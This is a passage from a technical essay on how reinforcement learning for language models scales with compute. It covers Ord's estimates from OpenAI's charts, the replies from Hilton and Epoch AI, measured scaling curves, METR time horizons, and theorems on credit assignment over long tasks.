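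Chaudhry measured how much training on format alone can raise accuracy. Rewarding the model for stating any final answer, right or wrong, raised its accuracy on randomly sampled attempts from 42.5 to 60.3 percent. When the model always chose its most likely next token, the same training lowered accuracy from 67.3 to 63.7 percent. Formatting can therefore account for much of a gain in sampled accuracy, which Rahman and colleagues also measured.

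Some researchers go further than Ord in thinking that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 98 of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and training with GRPO did not raise that number. But only two problems were left to solve, so the test could hardly have detected a new ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* takes the opposite view, that more reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they previously could not do however much computing power they used at inference.

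The evidence is stronger that the starting model has to be good. Rahman and colleagues left their smaller models out of the puzzle experiments because those models failed all 16 attempts at each puzzle and so had nothing to learn from. Solving some problems is not enough either. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum reward on eight mathematics problems after 55 steps, compared with 170 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it gained only 11 points on MATH, about a third of Qwen's gain. Llama had largely memorised the answers, often with reasoning that did not support them.

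The team then went back to the base version of that Llama model, pretrained it further on mathematics, and fine-tuned it on worked examples that included the full reasoning. After this preparation, reinforcement learning on a few problems carried over to new ones. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not have this effect.

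## October 2025 to December 2026: whether returns to reinforcement learning compute are poor

Counting bits gives a limit on what rewards can teach, but predicting how much a model will improve with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute requires measurements of performance against compute. In October 2025, Ord took such measurements from OpenAI's published charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. He estimated that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next.

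### How Ord read OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics test. One showed how accuracy rose with the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other how it rose with inference compute, which the model uses to answer a question. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that both axes were logarithmic and covered about a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The training line was half as steep, so Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

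The rounded percentages give a somewhat smaller number: at 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much. A second graph, from OpenAI's launch of o3, showed accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times for the same gain. Ord's figure is a reasonable rounding of both.

Ord also compared finished models. By his account, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. If matching the gain from an increase in inference compute takes the square of that increase in training compute, o3's extra training should help about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's charts showed roughly this. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on software and science benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase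 in training, but it is weak confirmation of the rule because Ord inferred the increase from the pattern.

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute matches a 100-fold increase in training compute. He then doubled the number of factors of ten in the inference figure, from three to six, which gives a 1,000,000-fold increase for reinforcement learning.

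| Where the compute goes | Increase needed for the same gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times |
| Inference | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 times |

The last row multiplies two uncertain exchange rates, and it extends a straight line a hundred times beyond the range that OpenAI's charts covered.

Ord thought that reinforcement learning had nevertheless been good value because companies began with so little of it. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold while at most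 doubling total training compute. Repeating that growth would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that housed them. He expected perhaps one more affordable tenfold increase.

### Why a constant handicap does not flatten the curve

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fitted the small amount of information in a reward, which he put at less than a ten-thousandth of what prediction provides per operation. Jacob Hilton, who had led the experiment with an adjustable horizon at OpenAI, pointed out that a constant disadvantage of this kind can't explain a shallower slope. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, as $a + b \log C$, and reinforcement learning needs $k$ times as much compute for the same effect. Its accuracy is then

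$$a + b \log \frac{C}{k} = (a - b \log k) + b \log C.$$

The factor $k$ moves the line to the right but leaves its slope at $b$. Even with a factor of 10,000, the next hundredfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as it does in pretraining. The line flattens only if the information per operation falls faster during reinforcement learning than it does during pretraining.

Hilton suggested three possible causes. The first was that results become more predictable as a model improves, though text does too, and developers can offset this in both cases by moving to harder material. The second was that episodes may get longer, because harder tasks take more reasoning. The third was overfitting, in which a model increasingly learns things about its training tasks that don't help on the benchmark. He expected overfitting to ease as the compute bill grew, because companies would no longer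 find it cheaper to increase compute than to make new tasks.

Ord replied that he had meant a qualitative connection, and agreed that a constant handicap had the wrong shape to explain his result. He thought longer episodes were part of the answer. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If the length of an episode is proportional to the number of steps so far, the compute for $N$ steps is

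$$C \propto 1 + 2 + \dots + N \approx \frac{N^2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \propto \sqrt{C}.$$

A hundred times as much compute therefore pays for only ten times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

$$\log N = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant},$$

and the slope against compute is half what it would be with episodes of a fixed length.

The square-root relationship is only approximate at DeepSeek's scale because response lengths did not start at zero. With those figures, going from 800 to 8,000 steps takes about 51 times as many tokens, rather than 100. Compute grows by more than the token count, though, because attention takes more compute per token in longer responses.

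Hilton agreed with the calculation and generalised it. If episode length grows as $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of steps, compute grows as $N^{k+1}$ and the slope falls by a factor of $k+1$. Linear growth in length gives a factor of two, but Ord's estimate requires a factor of three, because a million is the cube of a hundred. Length alone would produce that only if it grew as the square of the number of steps. Ord conceded that the mechanism probably explains only part of his result. It would explain the whole result if inference scaled as well as pretraining, but that contradicts the exchange rate he had used.

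Hilton himself guessed an exponent of 1.5 to 2, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He also noted that developers could limit the length of episodes. That works when a model has become wordy on the same mathematics problems, but on a task that requires more steps, a tight limit would stop the model from finishing.

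### Thin data and falling prices

Replying to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that, for a task a model can already do, more inference often seems a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. But it gave the 10,000-fold figure little weight, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it made up a small share of the total. Later methods may have a steeper slope, and companies had since put much of their effort into new kinds of task instead of pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible.

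Its other objection concerned the cost of long answers, which Ord had described as a lasting burden because a company pays it every time someone uses the model. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warned that this might partly reflect small models that do unusually well on benchmarks.

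Falling prices weaken Ord's point about deployment more than his point about training. Some of the savings, such as those from faster generation and better chips, make training episodes cheaper too. Others come from smaller models matching the performance of older, larger ones, which doesn't help a company that is training its largest model on tasks nobody has solved yet.

### Measured scaling curves

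Better data on training had appeared a few days before Ord's essay. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to measure how the pass rate on held-out problems rises with training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics for 100,000 GPU hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

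On a curve of this shape, going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute. With the team's recipe, called ScaleRL, $B$ was 2.01 in one set of comparisons, which means about nine times as much compute. With a different loss function, $B$ was 1.77, which means about twelve times as much. If accuracy could go from zero to 100 percent, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute to get from 20 to 80 percent would correspond to a $B$ of only about 0.3. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues tested on problems from the same collection as the training set, and a steep curve also flattens sooner.

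"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" found that training recipes differ in the performance ceiling they approach as well as in how quickly they approach it. In an early version of the paper's recipe, ScaleRL, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, well outside the error margin of about two points. The choice of starting model mattered even more. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI cited the study as evidence that better methods steepen the slope of performance against compute, since ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's, though at much smaller scales than o1 and o3.

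When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a response from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. The information-cost argument predicts the slower learning but does not cover the ceiling, and with enough compute the longer responses gave better results. The higher limit was still only about a thirtieth of a million tokens, though, and the paper left tasks with many rounds of action to future work.

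Their ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed collection of problems, so a company can raise it by improving either. The ceiling may also be far away. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most runs end long before the plateau, while accuracy is still rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In its tests on mathematics, that line predicted accuracy reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit it. Results varied more on coding and planning. Ord extrapolated much further beyond the data he used.

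Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports straight-line gains of this kind over thousands of steps, including on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model had seen no reasoning written by other models before reinforcement learning began. A straight line on this scale means that more compute still improves performance, but each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, the next ten points take another tenfold increase. Ord and his critics agree on that pattern but disagree about how steep the line is.

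### How to divide the compute among attempts

The returns a company measures also depend on how it spends the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU hours to study this with three starting models. They wrote the budget, counted in attempts, as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems in each step, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ is the number of steps.

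With few attempts per problem, a model improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger groups of attempts were slower at first but kept improving for longer, so the best group size $n$ rose with the budget, up to a point. In one series of runs, groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. A company that kept its groups small as its budget grew would therefore see returns flatten earlier than necessary. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size hardly mattered, but they compared only groups of 8 to 32 and held the total number of attempts per step fixed.

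Cheng and colleagues saw the same trend on easy and hard problems, but for different reasons. On the easy problems, which the starting model passed 30 to 60 percent of the time, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the hard problems, which it passed at most about 6 percent of the time, larger groups helped it find rare successes. At a pass rate of one in a hundred, a group of 512 attempts has a 99 percent chance of containing both a pass and a failure, compared with 8 percent for a group of 8. But the hard set reached its best group size sooner.

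They counted attempts because nobody can know in advance how many tokens a model will write, and they found similar rules when they checked using tokens. Groups of 512 attempts are practical on mathematics problems, but at a million tokens per attempt, a single group would take about half a billion tokens.

### Time horizons since o3

Ord's forecast can also be compared with how models later performed. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates for the first three models below. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, gives the next two in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on the last model.

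| Model | 50 percent time horizon, in human time |
|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 26-fold from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about horizons growing tenfold a year, included a guess that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. But Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for November 2026, which is still tenfold growth per year.

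The longest horizons are the least certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that the model could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update of the task collection, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Soon afterwards, correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the newest models are getting harder to measure.

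Equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the models in the table are past 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't account for their progress.

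### How much compute the companies used

Few companies disclose how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Including Ord's reading of the Grok 4 chart, the known figures range from a few percent of pretraining compute to about 100 percent.

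In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He credited rapid algorithmic progress. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this limit includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, because Kaplan said only "most".

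Ord had put the pretraining compute of models in o3's generation at about $10^{25}$ operations. A model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations therefore used less than ten times that amount in total, including reinforcement learning. This rules out a second millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute as the source of those models' improvement. However, the $10^{26}$ limit counts operations, and reinforcement learning uses more chip time per operation than pretraining, so its share of the cost could be larger than its share of the operations.

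This is consistent with Ord's slope, which describes what happens when a company increases compute and changes little else. Companies also improved their algorithms. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Part of that fall comes from reinforcement learning itself, because adding a small amount of it to a pretrained model was a new way to gain capability with little compute. "Algorithmic progress" and "reinforcement learning" are therefore overlapping explanations of the same gains.

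### What the record can attribute to reinforcement learning

Comparing models with nearly the same pretraining better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses what the later stage adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on an index that Anthropic computes from many capability tests.

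| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* states that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from GPT-4o, which would explain the matching losses.

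These comparisons show that most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came after pretraining. They do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also fine-tune on written examples after pretraining, and the index scores come from different test settings. Reasoning models also write far more before answering. Ord calculated that, in an early reasoning model, the ability to use chains of thought about 30 times longer contributed much more to the improvement than the gain at a fixed length did. But the model learned to use those longer chains through reinforcement learning, so the share of the improvement credited to reinforcement learning depends partly on whether the benefit of longer chains is counted as part of its effect.

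The timing of progress also supports a large role for reinforcement learning, though less directly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But greater spending did not bring a sudden leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical pace, and GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

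The effect of total compute is no easier to separate from other causes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Many explanations fit this pattern, including one in which compute matters mainly because it lets researchers run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

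The case for crediting reinforcement learning is weaker for 2026 because pretraining also improved quickly. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year than from 2022 to 2025. Capability measures did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers have not agreed on why.

AI systems also now help to build their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guesses that AI assistance causes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, proposes a different cause. Progress sped up about twofold at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, only once at each company. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup,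 so Anthropic's may be the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

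## 2025 and 2026: what theory says about tracing a result to an early step

A longer task takes more tokens per attempt, and the model may also need more attempts to learn it, because credit for one result has to be divided among more steps. If a model needs $N$ attempts of $T$ tokens each, training takes $NT$ tokens. Counting bits per token accounts for the growth in $T$ but doesn't show how $N$ depends on task length.

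Several groups have proved theorems about this second cost since 2025. Some found that $N$ grows as a modest power of the number of steps, and others that it grows exponentially. The growth rate depends mostly on how the steps combine into a result and on what happens after a mistake.

### When the result is a sum

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied a learner with a fixed collection of recorded attempts in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Every step earns a reward, but the record includes only each attempt's total. They proved that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from the separate rewards, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps $H$ (in this section, $H$ does not mean entropy). A polynomial factor, such as $H^2$ or $H^3$, grows far more slowly than an exponential such as $2^H$.

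The method fits a function that assigns a reward to every action in every situation, so that the rewards it predicts for each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the recorded attempts get each step right half the time, and the score is the number of right steps. Attempts with step 3 right score one point more on average than attempts with step 3 wrong. The other 19 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so it takes about 170 attempts for the difference between the two averages to reach three times its standard error. With 200 steps it takes about 1,800, which is the same linear growth that Hilton and colleagues found on MNIST. Fitting all the steps at once takes fewer attempts. If the scores are exact, a couple of dozen are enough for the 20-step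 task.

When a function is fitted to totals, its errors can cancel. It might score an early step too high and a later one too low by the same amount, and every total would still match. Jia and colleagues showed that this can't happen consistently if different attempts pass through the same situations. Suppose two routes lead to the same situation, and the function scores only the first route too high. For the totals to match, it would have to score the later steps too low after the first route but not after the second. Those steps look the same in both cases, so some of the totals come out wrong.

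The guarantee depends on how well the recorded attempts cover the behaviour that the model should learn. For each situation $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$, let $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the desired policy reaches that situation and takes that action, and let $d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)$ be the same probability in the recorded attempts. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

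$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)}.$$

If a good policy runs the tests before submitting its work in 90 percent of attempts, and the recorded attempts do so in only 9 percent, the ratio for that action is 10. The number of attempts the method needs is at most proportional to $CH^3$.

Some earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole attempts instead, which can give a much larger ratio. In the 20-step example, a policy that is always right takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is 2. But the policy produces perfect attempts $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often as they appear in the data.

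Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many more attempts are needed when only the total reward is visible. If each step is worth at most one point, getting within $\varepsilon$ points of the best policy takes on the order of $CH^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, $H$ times as many as with step rewards. The maximum score also grows with $H$, so reaching a fixed percentage of it takes a number of attempts proportional to $H^2$. In the hardest cases, a task with ten times as many steps would need 100 times as many attempts and, at the same number of tokens per step, 1,000 times as many tokens. The hard case in their proof has only two actions and an environment that responds without randomness, so the extra factor comes entirely from merging the rewards into one number.

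A language model in training collects its own attempts instead of learning from a fixed record. For that setting, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found a similar near-equivalence in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, under a related coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem that is easy with a reward at each step. With only a final reward, the number of episodes it takes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, so credit assignment can be hard even in a short task.

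### When every step has to succeed

Many long tasks don't give credit for each correct step. A program with 19 working parts and one broken part may fail entirely. Ren and Xie proved that when an attempt passes only if every step succeeds, a learner limited to a fixed set of attempts may need on the order of $2^H$ of them for a task with $H$ steps, even if coverage is good and the environment is completely predictable.

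In the 20-step example, an attempt with step 3 wrong never passes, and one with step 3 right passes only when the other 19 steps are also right, which happens once in 524,288 such attempts. The learner therefore needs about a million attempts to detect any difference, compared with a couple of dozen when the score was a sum. The two cases differ only in how attempts are scored, and the coverage coefficient is 2 in both.

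We could still treat pass or fail as a sum in which only the last step earns a reward. The result of Jia and colleagues would then apply, but the description of the situation at the last step would have to include whether anything had gone wrong earlier. The recorded attempts complete all 20 steps without a mistake about once in a million times, so the coverage coefficient rises from 2 to about a million and now grows exponentially with the number of steps.

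For a language model, the situation at each token is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient then essentially reduces to the ratio for whole attempts. But that ratio need not be large. The policy described earlier, which produces only the model's own successes in their original proportions, makes each successful attempt $1/p$ times as likely, where $p$ is the pass rate, and raises the probability of any partial attempt by at most that factor. The coefficient is therefore 2 at a pass rate of one half and 1,000 at a pass rate of one in a thousand, whether the attempt has a hundred tokens or a million.

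The pass rate is therefore the main condition for learning from results, and length adds a polynomial factor. The theorem also assumes that the learner starts with a limited set of candidate reward functions that includes the right one. On text, that means the model must recognise the same kind of step in attempts that differ in wording and detail.

### A signal that fades with distance

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asked how many results it takes to tell whether one particular step was right. The analysis covers factories as well as AI, since a chip's failure in its final test also reveals little about which stage of production spoiled it. It sorts the possible situations into abstract states, which for a language model would be the meaning of the work so far rather than its exact wording. The next state depends only on the current one, and different states can lead to the same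 next state, so each later step weakens the evidence about an earlier one.

In a simple example, an attempt is either on track or off track, and has a 5 percent chance of switching at every step. It passes if it ends on track. An attempt that is on track one step before the end is 90 percentage points more likely to pass than one that is off track. The difference is 12 points at 20 steps before the end, and half a point at 50 steps.

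Emadi measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the chi-squared divergence, $\sum (P-Q)^2/Q$. The contraction coefficient $\eta$ is the largest share of this divergence that can survive one step. In the two-state example the difference in probabilities shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, so $\eta$ is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence that a good or bad step $t$ causes immediately, which Emadi calls the signal strength. At most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of it remains in the final result. Ignoring a constant that depends on the error rate one accepts, the number of results needed is at least

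$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}.$$

Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the farthest that $n$ results can reach back from the end:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

Emadi applies this to a chip factory with 50 stages, 10,000 tested wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. With $\eta = 0.85$, the limit is $\ln 2000 / \ln(1/0.85)$, or about 47 stages, so final tests can't identify a fault in the earliest ones. With $\eta = 0.90$, the limit is about 72 stages, so final tests are enough. The same formula gives the other values below.

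| $\eta$ | Reach of 10,000 results | Results needed for a step 200 steps before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 47 steps | 650 trillion |
| 0.90 | 72 steps | 7 billion |
| 0.95 | 148 steps | 143,000 |
| 0.99 | 756 steps | 37 |

How far back a result can be traced depends on $\eta$, which Emadi does not measure for a language model. A three-state illustration (on track, minor error and fatal error) uses made-up transition probabilities, for which $\eta$ is at most 0.7. A million results with a signal strength of 0.1 could then be traced back about 32 steps. The experiments on signal decay use artificial chains with a chosen $\eta$, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that reasoning or software work behaves this way.

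Emadi also suggests that the theorem explains why the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested did poorly on early steps, because the final results may contain too little information about those steps. But in the eight-step parabola solution from that study, single steps changed the chance of success by 20 and 50 percentage points. Effects that large are easy to detect, so at least in that example, the critic more likely did poorly because of how it was trained than because of a lack of information.

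### More attempts or more checkpoints

Extra attempts extend the critical horizon slowly because $n$ appears inside a logarithm. Making ten times as many attempts adds 14 steps at $\eta = 0.85$ and 22 steps at $\eta = 0.90$.

Emadi argues that repeating attempts from the same starting point helps even less, because their results are correlated. If each pair of results has correlation $\rho$, then $W$ attempts are worth only

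$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6 and 500 are worth 5. In a test with a language model on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth about two.

This limit probably matters less for methods such as GRPO than it seems. When a model samples each attempt separately from the same starting point, the results are independent given that starting point. The measured correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others. This limits what we can learn about general performance from repeated attempts at a few problems, but we can still use those attempts to find which approach works better on a given problem, which is the comparison GRPO makes. Cheng and colleagues found that groups of hundreds of attempts could be worthwhile, as we would expect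 if the correlation came from differences between problems.

Measuring the work partway through shortens the distance between an early step and the evidence about it. In the 50-stage factory with $\eta = 0.85$, tracing results to the first stage requires about 16,900 wafers if they are tested only at the end. Adding one check at stage 25 lowers that to about 290. Emadi prices a final test at $10 and an intermediate check at $50, so the total cost falls from about $169,000 to about $17,000, even though each wafer costs six times as much to inspect.

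When every step blurs the evidence equally, even spacing is best, because the longest gap determines how many results are needed for the worst-placed step. Spacing $m$ checkpoints evenly reduces the longest gap to its minimum, $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up. A 1,000-step task with the factory's signal strength and 10,000 results would need at least 21 checkpoints at $\eta = 0.85$ and 13 at $\eta = 0.90$. More generally, the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to task length to keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially.

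Checkpoints should be closer together where steps lose more information. Emadi gives the example of 50 contacts between a company and a customer, where $\eta$ is 0.6 for the early contacts and 0.95 for the rest. With records of 1,000 customers, one checkpoint at contact 16 is enough, while one at the midpoint would come too late to identify problems at the start.

Developers who can't grade unfinished work directly can have a model complete it several times and count the successes, as *Math-Shepherd* and *VinePPO* did. Jia and colleagues proved that it matters how developers turn these counts into step rewards. Suppose the chance of success from the start is 0.5. Plan A raises it to 0.8 in the first step and keeps it there in the second. Plan B lowers it to 0.3 and then raises it to 0.9. If each step's reward is the chance of success after it, A gets 1.6 and B gets 1.2, so training favours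 the worse plan. If the reward is the change in the chance of success, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.4. The changes always add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so maximising them also maximises success.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

The polynomial and exponential results are compatible because they apply to different goals. Jia and colleagues seek a policy whose overall result is close to the best possible, and such a policy can get a step wrong if the step barely affects the result. Emadi seeks to judge a particular step, however little it matters. In the two-state example, detecting the effect of being on track 50 steps before the end would take tens of thousands of attempts or more, but a model that never learned to be on track at that point would lose only half a percentage point.

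Emadi's own explanation is that coverage becomes exponentially bad in long processes where any step may fail. That is true when one mistake ruins the attempt. In that case, if a model gets each step right with probability $q$, $\eta$ equals $q$. Getting the first of 20 steps right rather than wrong then raises the pass rate by $q^{19}$, which is 0.0002 percentage points at $q = 0.5$, 14 points at 0.9 and 83 points at 0.99. The first step is essential in every case, but it has little effect on the pass rate until the model is reliable at the other steps.

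The theorem assumes a fixed model, but training changes the model. A developer can first train on shorter tasks to raise the success rate per step. The results of long tasks then give information about much earlier steps.

Language-model agents can often notice and repair mistakes. An agent that introduces a bug at step 10 may find and fix it at step 40, when a test fails. Repairs weaken the link between the early step and the result, which makes credit assignment harder. They also keep the pass rate up, which improves coverage and makes the early mistake less harmful. A pass-or-fail reward barely penalizes a mistake that the agent reliably repairs, even if the repair takes thousands of tokens, so outcome rewards may produce agents that succeed but waste effort.

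Other early decisions stay in place. If an agent chooses an unsuitable database at the start of a project, the choice remains in its files and in the text it rereads, so later steps don't obscure its effect as they do in Emadi's model. The size of the effect then matters more than the number of steps that follow. If the bad choice lowers the pass rate from 60 to 30 percent, about 45 attempts with each choice are enough to detect the difference at three standard errors, whether the choice came ten steps before the end or a thousand. Detecting a drop from 60 to 59 percent takes about 43,000 attempts with each choice. Actual training would require more attempts, because they also differ in many other ways and the model has to evaluate many choices at once.

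### Learning which steps to combine

These theorems give the number of results a well-designed learner would need, but a policy gradient may not use them as well. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed what a simple policy gradient learns when a program checks only the final answer. Their model already has basic skills, such as adding two digits, and must learn which one to use at each of $S$ steps.

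They found that the direction of learning depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\frac{\text{probability of passing if the model uses the skill at this step}}{\text{probability of passing if it does not}}.$$

Training makes a skill more likely at a given step if its ratio there is above 1, and less likely if the ratio is below 1. If the right skill has a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$ at every step and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, the model learns the whole sequence. The number of training iterations needed is at most proportional to $(1+1/\alpha)S^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that depends on how often the model used the right skills at the start.

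This condition holds when a wrong step makes passing less likely but not impossible. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of passing by $\lambda$, which we can think of as the chance of recovering from it. Then $1+1/\alpha$ is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on the length of the task. This bound is 2 if the model recovers from half its mistakes and 10 if it recovers from 90 percent. Recovery slows the learning of individual steps because a mistake makes less difference to the result.

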